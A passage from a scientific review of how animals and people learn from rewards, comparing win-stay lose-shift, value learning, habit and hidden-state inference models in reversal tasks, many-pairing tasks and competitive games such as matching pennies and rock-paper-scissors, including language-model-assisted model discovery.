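All of these models assume that a mouse chooses in the same way throughout. Le, Yildirim and colleagues (2023), in *Mixtures of strategies underlie rodent behavior during reversal learning*, tested this assumption with 21 mice that turned a wheel. Turning it in the correct direction was always rewarded, and turning it the other way never was. The directions swapped after 15 to 25 trials if the mouse was performing well enough. Strict WSLS is ideal with such certain rewards and would be right on 93% to 96% of trials. The mice reached only 62% by the thirtieth session. They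 made an average of 1.9 errors before changing sides, and still chose wrongly on about a fifth of the last ten trials before the next swap.

In 20 of the 21 mice, accuracy varied more from block to block than a single strategy would produce. Le and colleagues therefore fitted a hidden Markov model that assigns one state to each block of trials. The state determines how soon the mouse changes sides after the better port switches, how abruptly it does so, and how often it errs afterwards. Each mouse had two to six states, and 17 mice had a mix of poor, intermediate and good ones.

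The researchers then simulated agents that learn values and agents that infer which port is better, sorted them into six groups by their behaviour, and assigned each state of the real mice to one of the groups. The share of blocks in which the mice behaved like the inferring agents rose from 9% in the first five days to 22% on day 30, but in most blocks they still behaved like value learners.

The evidence that behaviour varied is stronger than the evidence for these labels. When a single miss proves that the options have swapped, inference and WSLS lead to the same choices, so either could have produced the best blocks, except for a small share in which mice changed sides before the swap, which WSLS cannot explain. One of the value-learning groups also contains learners with learning rates above 1, which the usual delta rule does not allow. At a rate of 1.2, a miss lowers a value of 1 to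 −0.2, and a second miss raises it to 0.04. This group accounted for 39% of blocks on days 16 to 20, more than any other, but a second miss probably did not make an option more attractive to the mice.

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) also found evidence for mixtures. Across 64 sessions from nine mice in a reversal task, a model that alternates between several "intentions", each with its own way of choosing, fitted substantially better than a model with a single intention.

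### What dopamine adds

Mouse choices thus rule out a memory limited to the last trial. They do not show whether the longer memory is a value for each port, a belief about which port is better, or one of a few discrete states, because models of all three kinds can fit the choices well once they allow for habit.

For further evidence, Qü and colleagues measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens while the mice chose. They compared several models with a simple value learner that had separate learning rates for good and bad surprises and a bonus for repeating the last choice. The table gives each model's fit to choices (AIC) and to dopamine (log-likelihood, where higher is better).

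| Model | AIC for choices, relative to simple value learner | Log-likelihood for dopamine, relative to simple value learner |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian inference | −537 | +119 |
| Inference combined with value learning | −531 | +81 |
| Value learning with opposite updating | −362 | −19 |
| Value learning with forgetting | −646 | +19 |
| Recursive regression | −653 | – |
| Value learning whose learning rate grows with recent surprise | −656 | +20 |
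| Value learning that adjusts to unexpected changes | −678 | +23 |

The more elaborate value models and the regression had the best average scores for choices, but their lead over inference was not significant with only five mice. In simulations, the researchers could not reliably tell similar models apart by their choices. The paper's summary describes behaviour as favouring Bayesian models, which is true only in comparison with the simple value learner and the one with opposite updating.

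The models ranked differently when compared with dopamine signals, with both inference models well ahead. When a mouse switched ports and was rewarded, dopamine rose more if the port it had left had recently given a reward. A mouse that infers which port is better would expect little from the new port in that case, so a reward there is more surprising. A simple value learner keeps the two ports' values separate, so it predicts almost no effect. Value learning with opposite updating also predicts the effect, but it failed to match other features of the signal. For example, the value models predicted that surprise would keep shrinking towards zero over several rewards in a row, but dopamine still rose a little at each new reward, as if the mouse always allowed for a possible swap.

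The researchers left the regression out of this test because it has no obvious prediction error. Value learning with forgetting, a close relative of the regression, did much worse than inference. Models that predict the same choices can therefore make different predictions about the brain, but only after someone specifies which quantity in the model the brain is supposed to signal.

In *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus*, Mishchanchuk, Gregoriou and colleagues (2024) had mice choose between two levers, one rewarded on 70% of presses and the other on 10%. A model that infers which lever is currently better fitted the choices better than a value-learning model that updates only the chosen lever. After damage to the ventral hippocampus on both sides, the mice's switching looked less like inference and more like value learning. Damage on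 one side removed the signs of inference from dopamine signals on that side. In about 30% of the neurons recorded in this region, activity depended on which lever was better, regardless of which one the mouse pressed.

This is stronger evidence for inference than a better model fit would be, because the damage changed one kind of behaviour and left others largely intact. However, the two dopamine studies share several authors, and neither shows that the dopamine signal determines the next choice. In Qü and colleagues' data, adding learning from prediction errors to a pure inference model did not improve its fit to choices.

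A more direct test would examine cases where a mouse wins at one port, switches and wins at the other, because inference predicts an especially large surprise at the second win. Qü and colleagues had only 94 such sequences in 30,707 trials, because the worse port never gave a reward. Recording dopamine in Beron and colleagues' task should supply many more, since the worse port there gives one on a fifth of visits.

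## People learning many pairings: remembered outcomes in place of values

With only two options, a person who remembers recent outcomes often makes the same choices as one who follows a habit or one who has learned values. Giving people more to learn can distinguish these strategies, because working memory can hold only a few outcomes at once.

### A task that overloads memory

Anne Collins and Michael Frank introduced a task based on this idea in 2012. In each block, a participant learns which of three keys goes with each of several pictures, such as a cat, a cow and an elephant. The pictures appear in mixed order, 10 to 15 times each, and after every key press the participant sees whether it was correct. The feedback is always truthful and the right keys never change within a block, so a single correct press is enough to learn the right key for that picture. The number of pictures varies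 from two to six across blocks.

With two pictures, people are almost perfect after a few presentations. With six, they improve gradually. A delta rule alone cannot explain the difference, because it updates each pairing separately and so needs no more presentations per picture for six pictures than for two. Collins and Frank therefore combined a fast memory of limited size with a slower value learner. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, writes the mixture as

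P(key) = q × P(key under memory) + (1 − q) × P(key under the slow process), with

q = ρ × min(1, K/n).

Here n is the number of pictures, K is the number that memory can hold, and ρ is the weight on memory when all the pictures fit. If K = 3 and ρ = 0.9, the weight is 0.9 with two or three pictures and 0.45 with six.

Both processes store a number for each pairing of a picture and a key. The numbers start at 1/3, and a softmax with β fixed at 25 turns them into choices. In the memory process, a correct press sets the number to 1, a wrong press moves it towards 0, and the numbers for all other pairings fade back towards 1/3 on every trial. Memory is a delta rule with a learning rate of 1 after correct answers, plus fast forgetting. The full model also allows for occasional random presses and a tendency to repeat or avoid the last key.

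### The errors people repeat

Collins used this model to find out what the slow process learns, reanalysing seven data sets from 594 people, including children, students and people with schizophrenia. One candidate was the usual delta rule, with a correct press scored as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The other was a habit that grows with every press, right or wrong:

new H = H + α(1 − H).

Value learning and habit lead to opposite predictions about errors. Suppose that for one picture, someone has wrongly pressed the first key twice and the third key once. With α = 0.1, the delta rule gives the first key a value of 0.27 and the third 0.30, so a value learner would press the first key about half as often as the third. H is 0.46 for the first key and 0.40 for the third, so someone choosing by habit would press the first key about 4.5 times as often as the third.

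For every wrong press, Collins counted how often the person had already made that error with the same picture, and how often they had made the other possible error. In the six data sets with truthful feedback, people had usually made the chosen error less often than the other one, so they learned to avoid mistakes. This avoidance weakened as the number of pictures grew, and it seemed to disappear in four of the five data sets that included blocks of six pictures. In two data sets, people tended to repeat the error they had made more often late in learning in the larger blocks.

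A slow process that ignored errors would not produce this pattern, because memory still guides some choices when there are six pictures, and it steers people away from earlier mistakes. For the avoidance to disappear, the slow process has to push people back toward those mistakes. More random pressing could also hide the avoidance, but that much randomness would have made people much less accurate than they were.

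The model fits also favour habit over value learning. Collins tested versions of the slow process in which a wrong press counted as 0 (value learning), 1 (habit) or something in between. The habit version had the best AIC in all six data sets. Both it and the value-learning version from earlier work had seven free parameters, so the penalty for complexity was the same for each. Value learning still fit worse when the model let values fade or gave people a favourite key.

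### How a habit finds the right answer

On its own, this habit cannot learn from rewards, because it strengthens every press, whether or not it is rewarded. It becomes useful when memory guides enough of the presses. Suppose someone guided by memory presses the right key for a picture eight times and each wrong key once. H is then 0.71 for the right key and 0.40 for each of the others, and someone following the habit alone would choose the right key more than 99% of the time. Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig had already shown in 2019, with their "habits without values" model, that such a habit can lead to good choices.

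Collins also simulated a two-option bandit task, using a memory that held only the last reward from each option. The habit came to favour the better option, and more strongly the more often that option gave a reward, much as a value learner would. In an ordinary bandit task, a value-learning model could therefore fit choices well even if a very short memory and a habit produced them.

Unlike the choice kernel described earlier, the habit rule never weakens the keys that a person does not press. With enough practice, H would approach 1 for every key, and the habit would no longer favor any key over the others. Blocks of 10 to 15 presentations are too short for this to matter much, but a long reversal session would need a different rule.

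### Is the memory itself a value learner?

Collins finds no evidence of standard value learning in the data, but does not claim that people lack it. A model with all three processes also reproduced the pattern of errors, though its AIC was worse. Value learning may therefore have been present but too weak to detect. Collins also accepts that some untested form of it might explain the errors.

The conclusion also depends on what counts as value learning. The fast process uses the delta rule, but its limited capacity and rapid forgetting set it apart. This distinction is less clear in the seventh data set, in which 34 people received misleading feedback on 8% or 23% of trials. Collins let the memory's learning rate vary for these data, so the memory could average several outcomes. The best model again combined this memory with a habit that ignored outcomes. Someone who defines value learning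 as averaging rewards could argue that, in this experiment, value learning occurred in the fast process instead of the slow one.

Evidence from the brain is hard to reconcile with a complete absence of value learning. In a brain-imaging study, Collins and colleagues (2017) concluded that working memory interferes with how the dopamine system computes prediction errors. Collins now suggests that these error signals might support the fast process, or that the brain learns values that seldom control choices in such tasks.

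The result may not apply to other species either. *Adolescent and adult mice use both incremental reinforcement learning and short term memory* (2024) describes mice learning several pairings at once, with two possible responses. Modelling suggested that the mice combined value learning with strategies based on the previous trial, but did not use the usual kind of working memory.

### Loosening a value model step by step

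A much larger experiment also found that people replace old values instead of adjusting them. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, had 862 people repeatedly choose among four options. Each choice earned between 1 and 100 points, and the options' average payoffs drifted independently.

The researchers started with the best of 48 hand-made value learners and replaced its parts with small neural networks, which could learn any update rule that predicted people's choices. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted the choices of people whose data were not used to train it. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

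| Model | What determines the new value of the chosen option | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Best hand-made value learner | Old value and latest reward, by the delta rule | 60.6% |
| Flexible value learner | Old value and latest reward, by any rule | 60.8% |
| Value learner with context | Latest reward and the old values of all four options | 65.4% |
| Model with separate memory | Latest reward and a memory of earlier rewards | 68.3% |
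| Unrestricted network | Anything in the history | 68.3% |

Changing the formula for updating values hardly helped, so the delta rule was a reasonable choice among rules of its kind. The gain came from giving the model other information. In the model with separate memory, the latest reward determines an option's new value, regardless of its old value. The memory adjusts how strongly the reward affects the new value, and this adjustment changes gradually over as many as several dozen trials.

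Eckstein and colleagues fitted one network to everyone, so some of its advantage might have come from distinguishing types of people by their earlier choices. Their further analyses suggest that this does not explain the main result, though it may contribute.

### Programs written by a language model

Networks predict well but are hard to read. Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, instead searched for models in the form of short computer programs. Their method works as follows:

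1. A language model edits existing programs that predict the next choice from past choices and rewards.
2. The computer fits each program's parameters to half of a participant's sessions and scores its predictions on the other half.
3. Programs with higher scores are more likely to serve as the starting point for further edits.
4. After 100,000 steps, a second search simplifies the best programs without letting their scores fall below a set floor.

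The search used data from half of the participants in each data set, and the researchers tested the finished programs on the other half. The table compares the best-fitting programs with the best hand-made model and with a recurrent network. Each figure is the difference, in percentage points, between the typical probabilities that the two models gave to participants' choices.

| Data set | Programs against hand-made model | Programs against network |
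|---|---|---|
| People, four options with drifting payoffs | +5.8 | −0.9 |
| Rats, two ports with drifting reward chances | +0.5 | No clear difference |
| Flies, two odours with changing reward chances | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Monkeys, three pictures that new ones sometimes replaced | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Rats, choices that led to reward through an intermediate step | +1.4 | +0.2 |

The programs therefore captured nearly all the pattern that a network could find. The best-fitting ones were long and repetitive, but the simplest were estimated to take about 59% as much effort to understand as the hand-made models. Of the 58 programs, 54 still predicted choices significantly better than the hand-made models.

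For people, the programs at first seemed to update the chosen option's value gradually. When the researchers removed parts of the code, they found that a simpler rule was enough. The latest reward replaces the chosen option's old value, and the other three values drift towards a running average of recent rewards.

This leads to an unusual prediction. Suppose someone earns either 90 or 50 points from option A, then 70 from it on the next trial. Under the delta rule, A's value is higher if the first reward was 90, so the person should be more likely to stay. With overwriting, A is worth 70 in both cases. But the running average is higher if the first reward was 90, which raises the values of the other options, so the person should be slightly less likely to stay.

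As the programs predicted, a high reward on the latest trial made people more likely to repeat a choice, but high rewards from that option two to ten trials earlier made them less likely to repeat it. Eckstein and colleagues had found a related pattern, in which people stayed with an option more often when its latest reward was higher than the one before than when it was lower. Their finding does not independently confirm the result, because both papers analysed the same experiment and share several authors. Another possible explanation is that people expect a rising reward to keep rising.

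Overwriting brings this model close to win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS). If someone has not tried the other options for a while, the values of those options all lie near the recent average. The person then tends to stay when the latest reward is above that average and leave when it is below. This is a noisy WSLS rule in which the threshold for a win, called the aspiration level, moves gradually. Because of the softmax, a reward far above the average makes staying more likely than one just above it.

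Habit also changed abruptly in two of the simplified programs, where a single choice of another option could erase the tendency to repeat an earlier one. To test this, the researchers measured how often people returned to an option after a run of choosing it and one switch away. The chance of returning rose with the length of the run up to about five choices and then began to fall. The hand-made model's simulated choices did not show this fall, although that model also tracks rewards. This is evidence against the explanation that people ended long runs, and were then less likely to return, because the option had become worse.

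The programs for animals differed from those for people. Flies followed a delta rule whose learning rate changed over time, and rats used several learning processes that influenced one another. The programs for monkeys separated an option's novelty from its learned value, because the attraction of a new picture faded at a different rate from the effect of rewards. Overwriting therefore describes people in one task and is not a general replacement for value learning.

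### What very small networks show

*Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* uses models that fall between large networks and readable programs. These networks have so few units, often one to four, that the researchers could plot how each outcome changed the units' activity. Across six tasks, the networks predicted choices better than hand-made models that tracked the same number of quantities.

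For a network with one unit, the plot shows how much the log odds of choosing A over B (L) change after each kind of outcome, against the current value of L. Under noisy WSLS, a win at A always brings L to the same level, so the change is a constant minus L, a straight line with a slope of −1. Under value learning without habit, where learning and forgetting have the same rate α, the slope is −α.

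The researchers applied this method to two monkeys in a reversal task where the options paid off 70% and 30% of the time. The lines were curved, so the learning rate varied with how strongly the monkey already preferred an option. Repeated misses brought the monkeys towards indifference, whereas hidden-state inference would have made them prefer the other option. A two-unit network suggested that this happened because, after a miss, the chosen option's value drifted towards the other option's value instead of towards zero. Adding this drift to an ordinary value learner made it predict almost as well as the network.

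These monkeys resembled the win-stay, lose-randomise chooser described earlier, except that their preference faded over several misses instead of disappearing after one.

However, a network with few units can still produce abrupt changes in behaviour, because the number of units limits how many quantities the network tracks, not how many states it has. A single unit that jumps between two levels can implement WSLS.

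Such networks also need many trials. They outperformed hand-made models only with 500 to 3,000 per animal, more than most human experiments provide. For people, the researchers first trained a large network on everyone's choices, then trained a small one to imitate its predictions for each person. Even so, the best networks for people had 5 to 20 units, which makes them much harder to interpret.

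### A search that returned to values

Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, also had a language model write programs, but their search led back to value learning. One of their data sets came from 386 people who did a reversal task with three options. The best option was rewarded on 80% of trials and the others on 20%, and the best option changed every 15 trials.

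The researchers ran the search five times starting from a value learner with separate learning rates for good and bad surprises, and five times starting from a program that chose at random.

| Model | Average BIC for new participants | Range over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made value learner with two learning rates | 76.06 | – |
| Search starting from that value learner | 74.49 | 70.27 to 76.71 |
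| Search starting from random choice | 70.64 | 70.57 to 70.94 |

The best program from the first starting point used a single learning rate and let the values of unchosen options decay towards zero. The best program from the search that started with random choice was a plain delta rule with a softmax. This is some evidence for value learning, because that search had no value learner to copy. But the language model had presumably learned from many scientific papers that use delta rules, so it may have been more likely to write them than switching rules. Kwon and colleagues did not compare the results with a fitted WSLS model.

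The evidence for forgetting is weaker. The lowest score from the first starting point was only 0.3 points better than the lowest from random choice, and the average score was worse. Kwon and colleagues suggest a more direct test. If the values of unchosen options decay, then the longer people have left an option unchosen, the slower they should be to return to it after a reversal.

In a second task, people made two choices in a row before each outcome. When the search started from a more elaborate value learner, the best program it produced kept the values but added a separate adjustment after unrewarded trials, which could make repeating the last first-stage choice less likely. This combined a lose-shift rule with a value learner, much like the mixtures researchers had built by hand for the Iowa gambling task.

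Automatic searches can also find programs that predict a choice by using the choice itself or later events. Kwon and colleagues therefore rejected any such program. When they switched this check off, some searches reached much better scores, partly because their programs used this information.

### Which parts jump and which drift

Each of these models combines sudden and gradual changes, but they divide them differently.

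| Source and task | Option just chosen | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Collins, people learning keys for pictures | Memory stores a correct answer at once | Memories fade; habits build up gradually |
| Kasenberg and colleagues, people with four drifting options | Latest reward overwrites the old value | Other values drift towards the recent average; habit may reset after one switch |
| *Discovering cognitive strategies*, monkeys in a reversal task | Value changes by steps of varying size | The other value decays after a reward |
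| Kwon and colleagues, people in a reversal task | Value changes gradually | Other values decay towards zero |

The models make different assumptions about how the values of neglected options change. Some of these assumptions may be equivalent, because a softmax depends only on the differences between values. A model in which the chosen option loses value can therefore predict the same next choice as one in which the other options gain value.

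The difference between tasks in how people treated the latest outcome is harder to dismiss. The latest outcome replaced what people knew in the tasks where a single outcome was most informative. In the picture task, correct feedback settled the answer. In the four-option task, a reward usually lay within about 4 points of the option's true average, on a scale of 100. Replacing the old value entirely was still too large a change, because an ideal learner who knew how the payoffs varied would have used a learning rate of about 0.5 for an option chosen on every trial. In the reversal tasks, where even the best option failed on 20% or 30% of trials, the best models changed the chosen option's value gradually.

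## Games against an opponent who exploits habits

The rats and people who chose against a pattern-seeking computer, described earlier, were playing a version of *matching pennies*. Two players each pick one of two options, and one player wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. A habit that does little harm in an ordinary bandit task can lose many rewards here, because the opponent can learn to exploit it.

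### Why unpredictable play is best

Suppose the player who wants to match picks left with probability p, and the opponent picks left with probability q. The player's chance of winning is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

If the player picks left with probability 0.5, their chance of winning is 0.5 whatever the opponent does. If they pick left with probability 0.6, the opponent can always pick right and hold that chance to 0.4. The same reasoning applies to the opponent, so the game has only one *equilibrium*, in which both pick each side with probability 0.5 and neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

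Besides picking left and right equally often, a player has to make each choice independent of everything the opponent has seen. A player who strictly alternates picks left half the time, but an opponent who notices the pattern can win every round. In *rock-paper-scissors*, where rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time, again without any pattern.

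Strict WSLS fails badly by this standard. As in the guessing tasks, the rule amounts to copying the last outcome, which here is the opponent's last choice, so an opponent who alternates will win every round after the first.

| Round | WSLS player | Opponent | Result for the player | Player's next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | Left | Win | Stay |
| 2 | Left | Right | Loss | Shift |
| 3 | Right | Left | Loss | Shift |
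| 4 | Left | Right | Loss | Shift |
| 5 | Right | Left | Loss | Shift |

Noise helps the player only in proportion. Someone who follows the rule on 65% of rounds wins 35% of them against the same opponent.

Blum and Dutz proved the stronger result that, in rock-paper-scissors and similar games, an opponent can beat a strict WSLS player in nearly every round without knowing which moves beat which or ever seeing who won. The opponent can infer the results from the player's moves, since the player shifts only after a loss.

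### Monkeys against three computers

Lee, Conroy and colleagues (2004), in *Reinforcement learning and decision making in monkeys during a competitive game*, tested whether animals give up such habits when an opponent exploits them. Three rhesus monkeys looked at one of two targets and received juice if the computer had picked the same one. They faced three versions of the computer in turn:

- Algorithm 0 picked at random.
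- Algorithm 1 looked for patterns in the monkey's past choices.
- Algorithm 2 looked for patterns in both its choices and its rewards.

Soltani, Lee and Wang (2006), in *Neural mechanism for stochastic behaviour during a competitive game*, describe how the computer used these patterns. It calculated how often the monkey had gone right after each recent sequence of up to four trials, and kept the largest statistically significant departure from 50%. If the monkey's probability of going right was p, the computer went right with probability 1 − p. The monkey's chance of a reward was then 2p(1 − p), so weak habits reduced its rewards only slightly and strong ones reduced them much more. A monkey that followed WSLS on 73% of trials would be rewarded on about 39% of them once the computer detected the pattern, while one that followed it on 55% would still be rewarded on 49.5%.

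The table gives the monkeys' results. The rates of staying and shifting follow from the published rates of WSLS, repetition and reward.

| Computer | Monkey | Choices that fit WSLS | Stay after a win | Shift after a loss | Trials rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 0 | C | 66.7% | 74% | 59% | 49.7% |
| | E | 50.8% | 99% | 3% | 49.9% |
| | F | 57.2% | 75% | 40% | 48.9% |
| Algorithm 1 | C | 64.6% | 67% | 62% | 48.9% |
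| | E | 73.1% | 73% | 73% | 49.1% |
| | F | 63.3% | 64% | 63% | 49.5% |
| Algorithm 2 | C | 54.8% | 56% | 53% | 47.7% |
| | E | 53.5% | 52% | 54% | 47.0% |
| | F | 56.5% | 54% | 59% | 47.8% |

Against the random computer, no strategy was better than any other, and all three monkeys came to favour one side. Monkey E went right on 90% of trials. Algorithm 1 exploited these preferences, and they almost disappeared, but WSLS became more common over the following days in all three monkeys. Algorithm 1 could not detect WSLS because a WSLS player copies the computer's last choice. A copy of a random sequence is also random, so the monkey's choices alone contained no pattern. Algorithm 2 also used the monkey's rewards, and the rate of WSLS fell towards 50% without quite reaching it.

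At the rates in the table, the monkeys' remaining WSLS alone would have lowered their reward rate by less than one percentage point. Their reward rate was two to three points below 50%, so the computer must have exploited other patterns too.

In these monkeys, staying after wins and shifting after losses changed together. In Gruber and Thapa's rats, only shifting after losses was clearly above chance. The monkey results therefore give little support to the idea that lose-shift is a separate reflex, although the monkeys had far more practice than the rats. According to *Strategic Information Processing from Behavioural Data in Iterated Games*, each monkey made between 28,344 and 70,111 choices against each of the two exploiting algorithms.

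### How a value learner can look random

Lee and colleagues found that the monkeys' biases were consistent with value learning. Their model combines a softmax with the decay rule used to model the Iowa gambling task. Each target's value is multiplied by m from one trial to the next, and the chosen target's value also changes by g after a reward or by h after a miss.

This model includes noisy WSLS. If m is 0, only the last trial affects the choice, and setting g = 1 and h = −1 gives a 73% chance of staying after a win and a 73% chance of shifting after a loss, matching monkey E's rates against algorithm 1. A good fit therefore counts against WSLS only if m is clearly above 0. Against the random computer, the estimates of m were 0.99, 0.68 and 0.77, so the monkeys' choices depended on more than the last trial, though a lasting preference for one side could also raise m.

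Soltani and colleagues used the model to explain where the side preferences came from. When the computer picks at random, the average gap D between the two values changes as follows:

new D = m × D + (g + h) × (P(right) − 0.5).

While D is small, P(right) − 0.5 is about D/4, so each trial multiplies D by m + (g + h)/4. If this factor exceeds 1, even a very small preference grows. It was 1.48 for monkey E, 1.02 for F and just above 1 for C. Monkey E's h was also positive, so the monkey became more likely to repeat a choice even when it went unrewarded. The parameters came from the same biased choices they are meant to explain, so the calculation shows only that value learning could have produced the bias.

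An exploiting opponent reverses this process. If a value learner starts to favour the right, the computer chooses left more often, so the right is rewarded less often and the preference shrinks. Soltani and colleagues built a network of 2,000 simulated neurons that learned from rewards in this way, and it played almost at random against the exploiting computer. An animal can thus become unpredictable without a special means of choosing at random. When Soltani and colleagues added a process that slowly adjusts how the network learns, the model also reproduced the gradual rise of WSLS under algorithm 1.

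Later work with mice also found a mixture of values and habit. In *Pupil Correlates of Decision Variables in Mice Playing a Competitive Mixed-Strategy Game* (2022), mice played against a version of algorithm 2, and a delta rule combined with choice kernels described their choices well. Liu and colleagues (2024) used neural networks to discover models of matching pennies from animals' choices. These models combined perseveration and a tendency to follow rewards with short-term strategies that helped counter the opponent.

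### People after wins and after losses

Alternatively, players may switch between using what they have learned and ignoring it. Kikumoto and Mayr (2019) tested this in *Balancing model-based and memory-free action selection under competitive pressure*, using a fox-and-rabbit game with human players. Each player chose one of two rules for moving a circle. The fox won if both players chose the same rule, and otherwise the rabbit won.

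In most of the experiments, the opponent was a program that changed rules at a fixed rate, between 20% and 80% of trials, regardless of what the player did. Win-stay, lose-shift would win 80% of the time against an opponent that changed on 20% of trials, and win-shift, lose-stay would win as often against one that changed on 80%. So as the opponent's rate of change rose, a person who understood it should change more often after wins and less often after losses.

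After wins, people did roughly this. After losses, they changed rules about half the time, largely regardless of the opponent. Giving them a second instead of 0.3 seconds to prepare the next choice made no difference, and they did not make correspondingly more mistakes in carrying out the rule they had chosen, so a general lapse of attention is unlikely to explain the result. Besides responding to the opponent, people showed an ordinary win-stay, lose-shift bias and a tendency to repeat choices.

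Kikumoto and Mayr call the choices after losses "memory-free", which is too strong. In their fitted model, the opponent's rate of change still influenced people after a loss, but about 50% to 80% less than after a win. People could also produce these results without a model of the opponent. A value learner that kept separate values for staying and switching after wins and after losses could learn the right response to each opponent from rewards alone, although it would need an additional mechanism to learn less after losses.

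The more random people's choices became after a loss, the less often they won against these programs. Kikumoto and Mayr suggest that becoming more random could be a safe fallback against an opponent who is exploiting the player's habits, which these programs never did. In another experiment, 94 people played against each other in pairs. The opponent's behaviour had a smaller effect on their choices, and that effect almost vanished after losses. People with a stronger bias towards either WSLS or its opposite won more often, which suggests that their human opponents were not good at exploiting such habits.

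Brain recordings from 25 people gave some support to the idea that losses suppress information about the opponent. After a win, electrical activity over the middle of the front of the head reflected how often the opponent changed rules. After a loss, this information appeared but had almost disappeared by about 0.4 seconds after the feedback.

Kikumoto and Mayr compare their results with a 2014 study by Tervo and colleagues, in which rats exploited moderately strong computer opponents but chose at random against a strong one. The rats' change of approach lasted for sessions rather than single trials. It depended on the chemical messenger noradrenaline acting in the anterior cingulate cortex, towards the front of the brain.

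### Mice whose rewards stop guiding their choices

Chunyu Duan's laboratory has since looked for changes in the brain when an animal becomes unpredictable. Aloor, Gauld and colleagues (2025) describe the task, in which mice licked left or right while a computer searched their past choices and rewards for regularities. In *Behavioural and neural mechanisms for stochastic choices in mixed strategy games* (2026), Aloor, Sit and colleagues used a hidden Markov model to follow the mice's strategies as they learned. The mice moved from predictable strategies towards a nearly optimal random one. Using the same method, the researchers found a similar random strategy in monkeys playing the game, though the monkeys used it differently.

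The researchers also recorded activity across the upper surface of the mice's cortex. While the mice chose unpredictably, the cortex carried less information about earlier rewards but still responded strongly to the latest one. The strength of that response predicted the next choice when rewards guided behaviour, but not when behaviour was random. Aloor and colleagues conclude that the mice still registered rewards and became unpredictable by disconnecting them from their choices.

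Part of this result is true almost by definition. If the hidden Markov model labels a period as random because choices no longer follow rewards, an accurate reward signal cannot predict choices in that period. The more informative finding is that the signal remained strong, because the mice could have stopped responding to rewards altogether. It is also hard to reconcile with the explanation that the opponent merely keeps pushing a value learner back to indifference, since such a learner would still be slightly more likely to repeat each rewarded choice. But the recordings are correlational, so they can't show what breaks the link between the reward signal and choice.

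Noradrenaline may be involved. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Keeping your opponent guessing*, a summary of this work and a companion study, reports that dopamine tracked individual outcomes, while noradrenaline reflected information over a longer period and shaped the mice's broader strategy. This fits the earlier finding in rats.

### Rock-paper-scissors

In a game with three moves, such as rock-paper-scissors, a player who shifts after a loss must also choose which of the other two moves to play. Wang, Xu and Zhou reported in 2014 that people tended to repeat a winning move. According to Blum and Dutz, people also tended to shift after a loss to the next move in the order rock, paper, scissors. Someone who loses with rock therefore switches to paper, the move that just beat them, and an opponent who expects this can win again by playing scissors.

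*Negative outcomes evoke cyclic irrational decisions in Rock, Paper, Scissors* (2016) recounts the explanation that a conditional rule suits people with limited reasoning better than the equilibrium does. To follow the equilibrium, a player would have to keep track of three moves over hundreds of rounds and play each one a third of the time. But the conditional rule describes average tendencies, and a value learner with a short memory would also repeat winning moves.

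In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) examined the question with the kind of program search described earlier. They used records of 411 people who had each played 300 rounds against one of 15 computer opponents, or bots. On 90% of rounds, some bots followed a fixed rule, such as playing whatever would beat the player's last move. Others looked for patterns in the player's moves and countered them. Four language models, all released in 2025, played 20 games against each bot under similar conditions.

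Both people and language models won more often than chance against the simpler fixed bots. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people, mainly because they found the bots' patterns sooner, but people eventually reached a similar win rate. People did no better than chance against the three most complex fixed bots, while those three models beat chance against all but the most complex one. The smaller GPT OSS 120B got worse as the games went on. The bots that looked for patterns were harder for both people and models to beat.

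The researchers then compared the simplest programs that predicted each player's choices well. All of them combined learned values with a forecast of the opponent's next move.

| Player | What the learned values depend on | What the forecast tracks |
|---|---|---|
| People | Both players' last moves | How often the opponent plays each move |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | Both players' last moves | How often each move follows another |
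| GPT 5.1 | Both players' last moves | A larger table of patterns in the opponent's moves |
| GPT OSS 120B | Nothing else; one value for each move | How often the opponent plays each move |

The program for people also had a tendency to repeat moves. Its table of values can represent WSLS, because both players' last moves determine who won. If rock has a high value after rock beat scissors, and paper has a high value after rock lost to paper, a player who follows the values stays after the first result and shifts after the second. Each value depends on the last round as well as the move, so a player could learn WSLS gradually against one bot and unlearn it against another.

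The study did not compare its programs with a plain WSLS model, so it can't show how much of people's play a fixed rule would explain. The programs predicted people's choices much better than an established model from behavioural game theory and about as well as a neural network. However, they describe an average person, and Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues present the programs as hypotheses about how players decide. A program written for people predicted language models' choices less well than programs written for those models, and vice versa, so language models are poor stand-ins for human players in this game, even where their win rates look similar.

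### When the other player can gain too

Being predictable can help when both players stand to gain. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund reported in 1993 that WSLS, counting 3 or 5 points as a win, outperformed *tit-for-tat*, the rule of copying the other player's last move, in simulated populations whose members sometimes made mistakes. If one of two cooperating WSLS players defects by accident, that player earns 5 and keeps defecting, while the other earns 0 and shifts to defection. Both then earn 1, so both shift back to cooperation. After the same mistake, two tit-for-tat players would take turns defecting until another mistake occurred. The simulations gave each player a fixed strategy and let the strategies that scored well spread,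 so they do not show that any animal or person uses WSLS. Selection also depended only on the players' choices, so a value learner that made the same choices would have scored just as well.

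## Which rule suits which environment, and how it is chosen

How well a switching rule does depends on how reliably a loss indicates a change. If the better option is always rewarded, a single loss after choosing it proves that something has changed. But if that option often goes unrewarded, a chooser who switches after every loss will keep abandoning it because of bad luck.

### How many losses to wait for

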